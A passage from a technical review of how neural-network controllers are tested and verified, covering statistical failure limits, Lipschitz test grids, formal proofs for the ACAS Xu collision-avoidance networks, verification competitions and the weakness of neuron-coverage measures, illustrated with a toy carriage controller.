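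Some differences between the two groups remain. Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It also uses a national estimate to adjust for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, and that estimate may not fit these cities. Such errors would have to be very large to explain a fivefold difference. They would matter much more if the fleet were only 10 or 20% better than human drivers.

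### What the limits assume

The binomial formula applies only to independent runs. A simulator that reads the carriage's position a thousand times a second produces 10,000 readings in ten seconds, but they all follow from one starting position and amount to one test. Repeated runs can be just as redundant. Suppose the tester tries each of 100 starting positions with 100 different winds. The wind cancels out of the carriage's motion, so the 10,000 runs contain only 100 independent results. The correct upper limit is 3%, which is 100 times the 0.03% that the rule of three gives for 10,000 runs.

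The tester must also recognise failures. If the scoring program misses a share m of them, n clean runs give a limit on the failure rate of about 3/[n(1 − m)], so missing half the failures doubles the limit. A program that only checked whether the carriage had come to rest would miss every failure, because the stuck carriage is also at rest, 2.074 m from its target. The scoring errors in Weiser's gust tests were false alarms, which engineers tend to notice because they investigate reported failures. They have no reason to investigate a missed failure, because it is recorded as a success.

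The runs have to follow the operating distribution, and the limit may no longer hold if service conditions change. Finally, the controller must stay the same during and after the test. Waymo's figures don't meet this condition, because they combine all the software and hardware versions the fleet has used. The company says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for a meaningful comparison. The result is an average over past versions, and Waymo uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new version is safe to release.

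### Retraining and choosing between controllers

When a test reveals a failure, the natural response is to correct the controller. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad correction can make a program. They think the only way to become confident that a fix has introduced no new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards without the fix causing a failure.

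This applies strongly to neural networks, because retraining changes weights that affect the command at many inputs. Suppose the engineer retrains the carriage's network on examples around 2.05 m. The spike there disappears, but an identical one forms between 1.00 and 1.10 m, where the carriage starts much more often. The new controller fails about once in 47 runs, more than 800 times as often as the old one. Ten thousand clean runs of the old controller could not have revealed the new spike, but about 140 runs of the new controller have a 95% chance of doing so.

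If an engineer can show that the old and new networks give the same commands over part of the operating domain, the results of earlier runs that stayed within that part remain valid. Without such an argument, the count of runs without failure starts again from zero.

Choosing a controller because it passed its tests weakens the evidence from those tests, even when nobody retrains anything. If a team trains 20 controllers, tests each on 1,000 runs and keeps one that never failed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% for that controller's failure rate. But suppose all 20 actually fail in 0.5% of runs, on unrelated conditions. Each controller then has a 0.7% chance of passing all 1,000 runs, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 12.5%. With 100 controllers, it is 49%.

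The same thing happens with average scores. If 20 controllers are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance, the best measured score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors better than the true score. The effect is smaller when the controllers resemble each other, because they tend to do well or badly on the same runs.

If the team decides in advance how many controllers it will compare, it can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error by that number. For 20 controllers, the upper limit on the failure probability after n runs without failure becomes ln(20/0.05)/n, or about 6/n. Reaching the same limit as for a single controller then takes about twice as many runs per controller, which is often practical.

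The correction no longer works if the team studies the failures, retrains and tests on the same runs again. Each new controller depends on the earlier test results, and after enough rounds the network may have learned only those cases. The team should keep a fresh set of runs for the final controller and use it only once.

### Averages and tails

A failure probability counts every failure equally, whether the carriage stops two metres from its target or just outside the tolerance. An average score depends on the size of the error, but a rare large error barely changes it. The defective carriage stops 2.074 m from the target in 26 of every million runs and exactly on target in the others, so its average final error is 0.05 mm. Most engineers would prefer a controller that always stops 1 cm short, although its average error is almost 200 times as large.

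Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, warn that statistical testing can easily end up measuring only average performance. They give each run a robustness value, which is the smallest margin by which the system met its requirement during the run. If the closest a car comes to a wall is 1 m, the value is 1, and a violation makes the value negative. They apply risk measures to the robustness values of many runs and use the results to choose the least risky of several networks that drive a small racing car or steer an underwater vehicle along a pipeline.

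Two common risk measures describe the bad end of the distribution, called the tail. For an error, the value-at-risk at the 99% level is the size that 99% of runs do not exceed. The conditional value-at-risk is the average error in the worst 1% of runs. Here they are for the final error of the defective carriage:

| Level | Value-at-risk | Conditional value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 5 mm |
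| 99.9% | 0 | 53 mm |
| 99.99% | 0 | 0.53 m |
| 99.999% | 2.07 m | 2.07 m |

The failures don't affect value-at-risk until the level is high enough for them to make up the whole remaining tail. Conditional value-at-risk includes them at every level, but its value depends heavily on the level chosen. At 99%, the defective carriage still looks better than the controller that always stops 1 cm short, but at 99.9% it looks five times worse.

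The table uses the carriage's known failure probability. A tester has to estimate the same quantities from runs, and after 10,000 runs without a failure, every estimate is zero. By the rule of three, the tester can still be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of runs have an error larger than the largest one observed, so the sample can support a value-at-risk up to the 99.97% level.

For conditional value-at-risk, the tester also needs to know the largest possible error, because the average of the tail depends on errors that no test has yet produced. The carriage can't end up more than 3 m from its target, so if at most 0.03% of runs end badly, the conditional value-at-risk at the 99% level is no more than 9 cm, compared with a true value of 5 mm.

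## Can a network fail between inputs that passed?

A run of clean tests limits how often a controller is likely to fail, but the controller could still fail at any input nobody tried. The carriage's command is correct at all 61 evenly spaced position errors from −3 to 3 m. A network without the spike, or with a spike a hundred times as tall, would give the same 61 commands, so the tests can't distinguish the three networks. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that whoever trains a network can plant a fault that no practical number of queries will find.

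An engineer can draw conclusions about untested inputs only with an assumption that relates them to the tested ones. The usual assumption is a limit on how quickly the network's output can change as its input changes.

### A limit on the slope

The Lipschitz constant L of a command u is the smallest number for which

|u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L |x − y|

for every pair of inputs x and y in the domain. For a function made of straight pieces, it is the steepest slope of any piece. With the wind held fixed, the carriage's constant is 40.5 m/s per metre, the slope on the falling side of the spike.

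Suppose the tester divides the domain into intervals of width h and tests the middle of each. No input is then more than h/2 from a tested value, so its command differs from the nearest tested command by at most Lh/2. To keep this difference within a tolerance ε, the spacing must satisfy

h ≤ 2ε/L.

With a tolerance of 0.5 m/s, the spacing h for the carriage tests is 1/40.5 m, or about 2.5 cm, which divides the 6 m domain into 243 intervals. Four of the tests land on the spike, and the one at 2.049 m reveals the fault because the command there is 0.95 m/s away from the target. Without the spike, L would be 0.5 and three intervals would be enough.

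Even this grid can't establish which way the command points within 1 m of the target, because the correct command there is smaller than the 0.5 m/s tolerance.

The number of points rises steeply with the number of inputs. The same spacing on five inputs takes 243⁵, or about 8.5 × 10¹¹, points. This assumes that the constant of 40.5 still holds when all five inputs change at once and that distance is measured as the largest change in any one input. A computer that evaluates a million commands per second would finish in about ten days. If each point were a three-minute closed-loop run, one simulator would need almost five million years.

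### Where the constant comes from

The formula needs a value for L, which engineers seldom know. They can calculate an upper limit from the weights, but simple calculations overstate L. The carriage's position enters five units of the network, whose slopes have sizes of 0.5, 0.5, 40, 80 and 40. Adding these gives a limit of 161, four times the true constant. The sum assumes that all five units are active together and change the output in the same direction, but r(e) and r(−e) are never both active, and the slope of −80 cancels the two slopes of 40. With L = 161, the grid needs 966 intervals on one axis. On five axes, it needs nearly a thousand times as many points as it would with the true constant.

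In a deeper network, the simplest method calculates such a limit for every layer and multiplies them, which also multiplies their errors. If the limit for each of six layers were four times too high, the result would be about 4,000 times too high. An exact calculation has to work out which units can be active together, and n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

Estimates from samples, by contrast, are too low. Between neighbouring points of the 61-point grid, the carriage's slope is always −0.5. A tester who took 0.5 as the constant would conclude that tests 2 m apart were close enough, and that 61 points were far more than necessary. The survey *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) mentions a refinement that uses extreme value theory, the statistics of record values, to extrapolate from sampled slopes to the steepest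 one. This can work only if the sample contains some hint of the steep region, and these 61 points contain none.

Aircraft engineers nevertheless used Lipschitz constants early on, for networks much simpler than today's. *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications* (Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski, 2002) analysed networks built from polynomials, which were meant to replace lookup tables in aircraft control. Its method gave guaranteed limits on the output and its error for all inputs, without testing every combination. The US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying a software tool based on the method. Lookup tables suit this method because they give the right answer at each of their points, so it only has to bound the network's behaviour between them.

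### Compressing a collision-avoidance table

The most closely studied networks of this kind also replace a table, in this case the one in ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, ACAS Xu advises the aircraft, called the ownship, how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

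The table discussed in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) uses seven quantities to describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they are no longer separated vertically, and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations, the table holds a score for every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the best score. An optimisation program computed the scores by balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts.

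The table takes up more than 2 GB even after its designers downsampled it by a factor of 180, which is too much for older certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues trained a 2.4 MB network to reproduce the scores. Its advisory differed from the table's at about 2% of the table's points. Because the network was 50 times slower, they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical separation times and five previous advisories.

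Julian and colleagues compared the final networks with an updated table in 10 million simulated encounters with sensor noise. The probability of a near mid-air collision (passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) was 1.451 in 10,000 for the networks and 1.472 in 10,000 for the table. If every encounter is weighted equally, that is 1,451 near collisions against 1,472, a difference well within chance. An earlier set of networks was clearly worse, at 1.846 in 10,000, so the simulations were useful for finding and correcting a general weakness. But the simulations tested only some of the possible encounters, and Julian and colleagues say that simulation can't guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

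### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification replaces the tests between grid points with a proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. The carriage example is simple enough to verify by hand. The property is that, with no wind, the command points towards the target, meaning it is negative, everywhere from 0.1 to 3 m. The command is linear between successive points at 0.1, 2.00, 2.05, 2.10 and 3 m, so its largest value must lie at one of these five points. It is negative at four of them but +0.975 m/s at 2.05 m, which is a counterexample. If all five values had been negative, they would have proved the property for the whole range.

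A larger network has too many pieces for this. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking most of the combinations in practice. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of deciding whether a set of linear equations and limits has a solution.

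The engineer asks Reluplex for an input that violates the property. The program starts with trial values for all the units and temporarily allows some of them to break the rule r(x) = max(0, x). It then repairs the broken values one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, only after repairing the same unit five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, and after splitting on about a tenth of the units it could often settle the rest without further splits. If it finds values that satisfy every constraint, they are a counterexample. If it eliminates every case, no violating input exists.

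Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on the prototype networks:

| Property | Networks proved | Networks refuted | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | 0 | 0 |
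| Six properties, each for a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Proving one property of a single network took 50 hours. Reluplex refuted one of the six single-network properties. That property required the system, after a weak left advisory, to continue the advisory or declare the conflict over if vertical separation was ample. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining.

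The 35 refutations in the second row turned out to be harmless because the property was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers later judged this acceptable.

Katz and colleagues also proved that small input changes around chosen points leave the advisory unchanged. They tried five points and five sizes of change, up to 0.1 in the network's input units. At one point the advisory stayed the same for every change up to 0.1, while at another it did so up to 0.025 but not up to 0.05. Such proofs have an advantage over a single Lipschitz constant because they use the network's behaviour around each point instead of its steepest slope anywhere, but they don't show that the original advisory was right.

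### Carrying the proof through the loop

None of these properties guarantees that the aircraft will avoid each other. The system issues a new advisory every second, and a sequence of individually sensible advisories can still end in a collision.

A Lipschitz constant for the command is little help in closed loop. When two runs of the carriage start close together on the rising side of the spike, the gap between them grows by a factor of e^(39.5t). After one second that factor would be about 10¹⁷ if the slope continued that far. The final position has no Lipschitz constant, because it jumps at the boundary between success and failure.

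Reachability analysis follows whole sets of states instead of single runs. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divide the possible encounters into small cells. For each cell, a verification tool finds every advisory the network could give anywhere inside it. The method then uses the equations of motion to bound where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that overlaps this region. It repeats these steps until it marks a collision cell or the set of marked cells stops changing. If the set stops changing and contains no collision cell, the system is safe for all later times.

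The method is conservative because it assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible throughout it. In the carriage example, the cell from 2.0 to 2.1 m contains commands in both directions, so the analysis has to allow for the carriage staying there, which it can in fact do. In general, though, a cell may be marked as a collision only because of the approximation, so a failed proof is not evidence of a collision.

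Julian and Kochenderfer used two simplified systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X, which *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) still uses as its example. One of them, VerticalCAS, advises climbs and descents. They proved it safe against an intruder in level flight, even if the pilot's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s². When they assumed the pilot might take three seconds to respond, they found many possible near-collisions. The system would reverse its advice because the pilot hadn't yet followed it, and then reverse it again. After adding a rule against a second reversal, they could prove it safe again.

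The proof for HorizontalCAS, which advises turns, required 74.1 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. It guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet, but only for an intruder at 185 ft/s and an ownship at 200 ft/s, both turning at exactly the assumed rates. The proof failed when the turn rates could vary slightly. With new networks that alerted more often, it held for deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove safety with errors of up to 5% in the measured position.

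### Collisions in the original networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 original networks over the full range of speeds by working backwards from collisions. They divided all near-collision states into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated which states could have led to it one second earlier, kept those in which the networks would have given the required advisory, and continued back until no states were left or the aircraft were out of range of each other. They rounded each state to a grid before feeding it to the networks, which made the number of possible inputs finite, so the program could run the networks on every input instead of analysing their internal layers.

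The program found collisions in this rounded system within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the starting positions with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft collided again. They had made the conditions as easy as possible, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed.

In one case, the ownship was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to +180°. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A tester who thought of the jump could easily include it in an ordinary sweep.

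Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounded inputs, and only under narrower conditions. One proof fixed both speeds at the values used for HorizontalCAS. Another covered the full range of intruder speeds but required the ownship to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, which is faster than an airliner cruises. At 964 ft/s, they found another collision with the original networks. Rounding could become part of the design, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table and is much easier to check. They expect rounding to reduce performance slightly.

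In the same study, Bak and Tran also tested random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each under the same easy conditions, drawn evenly from the full range of speeds and angles. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average, so simulation finds the problem in that case. With the aircraft converging vertically, the average was 0.07, which gives a single batch a 93% chance of containing none. In those encounters, no ownship that collided was flying faster than 343 ft/s, so all 150 million runs missed the region around 964 ft/s.

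The earlier simulations by Julian and colleagues also contained near-collisions, at roughly the same rate for the table and the networks. But those simulations included sensor noise and manoeuvring intruders, so nobody could tell whether the advisories had caused the near-collisions. The backward search settled that question for the cases it found. It did not measure how often those cases would occur in real traffic, and the overall collision rate can still be lower with the system than without it.

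Some methods try to combine the two kinds of answer. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that ordinary reachability analysis treats a system as unsafe if any permitted manoeuvre leads to a collision, however unlikely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates lower and upper limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network violates one of its properties. These limits depend on how often each input occurs, so calculating them also requires an operating distribution.

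### How large a system can be

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Researchers compare them every year in a competition with common problems and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe 30 sets of problems with 553 networks in total. ACAS Xu is still among them, with 186 questions and a limit of 116 seconds for each, as in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Some of these questions originally took days. Other problem sets range from tiny controllers to large image classifiers:

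| Problem set | Task | Adjustable numbers in the network | Inputs that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a simulated quadrotor | 275 | 6 |
| Cersyve | Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 |
| ACAS Xu | Turn advisories | 13,000 | 5 |
| LinearizeNN | Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

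A problem may be included even if no tool solved it. The largest network is less relevant to control than its size suggests, because the problems posed for it involve small changes to particular pictures, with no machine responding to the network's output. The control problems all have few varying inputs.

Closed-loop proofs depend on the plant as well as the network. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) study a taxiing aircraft, whose state is its sideways position, forward position and heading, and a rover with a neural-network controller. Many reachability tools enclose the possible states in boxes or other simple shapes. These shapes can also include states that the system can't reach, and this excess can grow until the tool can't certify a safe system. Lin and colleagues instead calculate,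 for each state, the smallest safety margin the machine would have up to a fixed time under the most harmful disturbances and measurement errors. If this margin is positive, the state is safe.

This gives tighter results when the calculation is exact. For the rover's network, Lin and colleagues use a verification tool to bound the possible commands, which makes the results somewhat conservative again. Each extra state variable also multiplies the number of grid points needed to compute V, as it does for the test grid used with the Lipschitz constant.

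Some controllers remain hard to verify. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control*, Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) tried to verify controllers for centimetre-scale drones that glide like winged seeds. Special training made the controllers more robust, but the drone's complicated motion and the limitations of the verification tools restricted what they could prove. They report that their system differs substantially from the usual problems in verification competitions, so a tool that does well in those competitions may not do well on a new machine.

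### What a proof assumes

A proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. The harmless refutations of ACAS Xu came from a property that was too strict. A property that is too weak is more dangerous because the proof succeeds. For example, a proof that the carriage always comes to rest would succeed despite the spike.

A closed-loop proof also depends on the model of the plant. With the same networks, VerticalCAS was safe when the pilot responded promptly but unsafe when the pilot was slow. In the LSNC-ReLU problems, the designers made verification easier for the tools by replacing the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof then holds for the approximation, and someone has to show separately that the real quadrotor behaves closely enough like it.

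Verification tools can themselves be wrong. Many assume the network calculates with exact numbers, but real computers round at every step. The 2026 competition had to revise its rules because a small allowance for rounding could make a proof and a counterexample both count as correct. It gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one problem set contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that claim a property holds when it doesn't. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work on vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months. An engineer using a verification tool in a safety case would want evidence that it is sound, such as a proof that an independent program can check.

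Camera inputs are the hardest to specify. An engineer can state the permitted distances and speeds for ACAS Xu in a few lines, but no list of pixel ranges describes all the pictures that a camera on a wing might take. Allowing each pixel to change slightly covers some noise around one picture, but not rain, a different runway or the wing's shadow that caused errors in the taxiing network He and colleagues tested.

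In the LinearizeNN problems, a second network generates the runway picture from the aircraft's position, its heading, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The tool can then verify the generator and the controller together, with only these four inputs. The proof covers every picture that the generator can produce, but it doesn't cover the shadow if the generator never draws it.

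Lin and colleagues assume that the position and heading estimated from the camera are wrong by no more than a fixed amount, and prove safety for every error within that limit. The proof doesn't model the pictures themselves, so it works with any camera and any image network, but engineers still have to set the limit. If they use the largest error in a set of test pictures, they are again relying on a sample, and a single unusual picture can produce a larger error.

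## Do coverage measures show when testing is complete?

Engineers who have no proof for a network must decide when they have tested it enough. For conventional software, they base this decision partly on a coverage measure, the proportion of the code that their tests have exercised. Researchers have proposed similar measures for a network's neurons and its operating domain.

### Coverage of ordinary software

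In civil aviation, engineers test software against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests run, as Goodloe describes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. For the most critical software, the DO-178C guidelines require modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must use every entry and exit point of the program and make every decision, and every condition within it, come out both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the decision while the other conditions keep their values.

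Suppose a program applies the brakes if the vehicle is fast and an obstacle is near, or if the driver presses the pedal. Four tests achieve MC/DC:

| Test | Fast | Obstacle near | Pedal pressed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | on |
| 2 | no | yes | no | off |
| 3 | yes | no | no | off |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in speed, tests 1 and 3 only in the obstacle, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pedal. Covering every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, it would take 1,024, while MC/DC often needs only 11.

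If tests written from the requirements never run a piece of code, the coverage gap means that a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

A neural network's code contains hardly any decisions. The main one is whether a ReLU unit's sum is positive, and all the units can share the line that checks this. In the carriage's network, a test at e = 1 m makes the sum inside r(e) positive and the sum inside r(−e) negative, so the check has both outcomes and MC/DC is complete after one test. If the programmer wrote a separate line for each of the seven units, two tests would be enough, for example e = −1 m with a wind of −0.1 and e = 2.5 m with a wind of 0.1. The network gives the correct command in both.

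The carriage's defect lies in the weights 40, −80 and 40, which the program reads as data. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023) argues that structural coverage therefore can't detect unintended behaviour or insufficient training data in a network. No weight or line of the code represents a design choice that an engineer could trace to a requirement.

### Coverage of neurons

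*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced a measure that depends on the weights. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold t in at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above t in some test) / (all neurons).

Neuron coverage leaves more room for improvement than code coverage does. In *DeepXplore*, a standard set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits reached neuron coverage of only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three networks tested.

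The three units that form the carriage's spike show how the calculation works. Here the threshold is zero.

| Position error e | r(e − 2.00) | r(e − 2.05) | r(e − 2.10) | Command, no wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 m/s, correct |
| 2.50 m | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | −1.25 m/s, correct |
| 2.04 m | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | +0.58 m/s, wrong direction |

The first test alone covers 0% of these units, and adding the second raises coverage to 100%. The third test reveals the fault but does not increase coverage, so a tester who stopped at 100% would never run it.

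On other networks, 100% coverage may be impossible. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and three neurons in its first hidden layer. The neurons' weighted sums are 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The input (0, 1) activates the first and third neurons. The second neuron's sum is never positive, so no permitted input activates it, and coverage of this layer can't exceed 67%.

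Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, scaled each layer's outputs from 0 to 1 and measured the coverage of unaltered test images on eight networks. Average coverage was 86% with a threshold of 0, 23% with 0.2, 5% with 0.5 and 1% with 0.75. The definition of neuron coverage doesn't specify which of these figures would indicate adequate testing.

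### Finer measures

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes many successors to neuron coverage. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's output range into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the expected range. Surprise coverage measures how much the network's internal response to a test differs from its responses to the training data.

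A test suite can achieve full k-multisection coverage and still miss the carriage's defect. With ten sections for each of the three spike units, one test at 1 m and nine at 0.1 m intervals from 2.195 m to 2.995 m fill all 30 sections, but none falls on the spike.

Neural Coverage (NLC) uses the variance of each neuron's outputs and the covariances between neurons in the same layer, rather than thresholds or sections. Kim and colleagues object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two further tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lower it to 62.5, although the larger set tests everything the smaller one did.

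To deal with this, NLC counts a new test only if it raises the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests. In the example, it is 100 if the tests with ±10 come first and 62.5 if they come last. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so it can help a program search for varied tests but can't indicate when to stop.

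Other measures are based on how neurons act together. Sun, Huang and colleagues adapt MC/DC to neural networks in four ways in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. One of these criteria, Sign-Sign coverage, requires two tests for a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next. From one test to the other, the first neuron must switch on or off and the sign of the second neuron's value must change, but no other neuron in the first neuron's layer may switch.

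This would find the carriage's fault. Let r(e − 2.00) be the first neuron and the command be the second, with no wind. The first neuron switches on alone only between 2.00 and 2.05 m, and the command becomes positive only above 2.025 m. One of the two tests must therefore lie between 2.025 and 2.05 m, where the command points the wrong way.

The measure works so well here because the carriage's controller has a single small layer whose units switch exactly where the defect is. In a large network, most sign changes probably have nothing to do with a fault.

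### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Early support for these measures came from tests built with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Adding such examples to a test set tended to raise its coverage. Li, Ma and colleagues doubt that higher coverage explains why such tests find faults (*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, 2019). They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the measures define, while natural examples were very sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find faults whatever coverage it reaches.

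Harel-Canada and colleagues compared the coverage of 2,095 test sets with the share of images in each set that the network got wrong. They tested eight networks, including two that steer a car from camera images. They made the test sets by altering groups of 100 images with two standard attack methods under various settings. To raise coverage, they added a term to each attack that rewards spreading activity over more neurons.

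This gave 64 comparisons, one for each combination of network, attack and threshold. Only two showed a strong positive correlation, and in 33 the correlation was negative. For the steering networks, no correlation was above 0.30.

The design probably accounts for part of the negative result. The attack and the added term compete for the same small changes to the image, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest weight. But any program designed to raise coverage and find faults at the same time has a similar conflict.

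Higher coverage also made the tests less varied. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues took 30 images of each digit and altered them until coverage rose by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as eights, because eights activate more neurons than other digits. Earlier programs guided by neuron coverage had turned some driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer.

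Several other studies also found little connection between coverage and faults:

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) | Neuron coverage and an estimated robustness score | Correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 |
| *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) | Sign-Sign coverage and the share of adversarial images, in 200 test sets of 1,000 images | Correlation of −0.54 |
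| *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) | Several coverage measures and the number of faults found by selected test sets | Significant correlations were rare |

The first study also found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the Lipschitz constant, so coverage doesn't indicate how sharply the network's output can change between test inputs.

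Almost any unfamiliar input raises coverage a little. To separate the effect of faults from that of novelty, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, compared inputs that cause errors with inputs that contain only harmless noise. The inputs that cause errors added only 0.32% more coverage than the noisy ones. Using coverage to guide the search for new tests produced slightly more adversarial examples, though the paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. The study tested language models, which are much larger than most controllers.

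Some researchers still defend the measures. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) presents them as an aid to understanding and debugging a network. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, coverage correctly reflected the variety of a test set in 26 of 33 configurations, and the balance between its categories in 30. Harel-Canada and colleagues acknowledge that code coverage is not strongly correlated with finding faults in conventional software either. Aviation still requires it.

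The comparison with aviation is limited because engineers can investigate an unused line of code and decide what is wrong, but an inactive neuron gives them nothing comparable to investigate. Low neuron coverage can still be a useful sign that the tests are too similar, but high coverage is poor evidence that testing is complete.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set with the same biases as the training data can reach high coverage, because neurons represent features the network learned in training. For example, the taxiing network that He and colleagues tested was trained on morning images, which lacked the wing's afternoon shadow. If no neuron responds specifically to that shadow, omitting it from the test images won't leave any neuron inactive.

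### Coverage of the operating domain

Engineers can instead measure how much of the operating domain the tests cover. They list the conditions that matter, divide each condition's range into intervals called bins, and count the bins that contain at least one test. The result doesn't depend on the network, so it remains valid after retraining.

The carriage's domain has 12 bins, each 0.5 m wide. One open-loop test in the middle of each, from −2.75 to 2.75 m, gives 100% coverage, and every command is correct. The defect lies in the bin from 2.0 to 2.5 m, but the only test there, at 2.25 m, misses it. A random test in this bin would have about a 10% chance of giving a command in the wrong direction. One test per bin is enough only if the controller behaves the same way throughout the bin, and the engineer is still trying to find out whether it does. The same 12 tests reveal the defect when run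 in closed loop, but coverage is 100% in both cases.

Separate counts for each condition don't show which combinations the tests include. Combination coverage therefore counts the pairs or triples of settings that occur together, as in the t-way test designs used for sweeps. For n factors with v settings each, there are

C(n, t) × vᵗ

combinations of t settings. The engineer can apply this count to any set of tests, including recordings that nobody planned as a test design.

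Suppose an aircraft uses a camera to taxi, and its test conditions vary by four factors with two settings each. Suppose also that its network fails when a low sun shines from a clear sky onto a wet runway, because the reflection hides the centreline.

| Test | Sun | Sky | Runway | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | clear | dry | calm |
| 2 | low | overcast | wet | strong |
| 3 | high | clear | wet | strong |
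| 4 | high | overcast | dry | strong |
| 5 | high | overcast | wet | calm |

The first three tests include all eight single settings, 17 of the 24 pairs and 12 of the 32 triples. All five tests together include every pair, so the aircraft has taxied under a low sun with a clear sky, under a low sun on a wet runway, and under a clear sky on a wet runway. But the five tests include only 20 of the 32 triples, and the dangerous combination of all three conditions is among the 12 missing.

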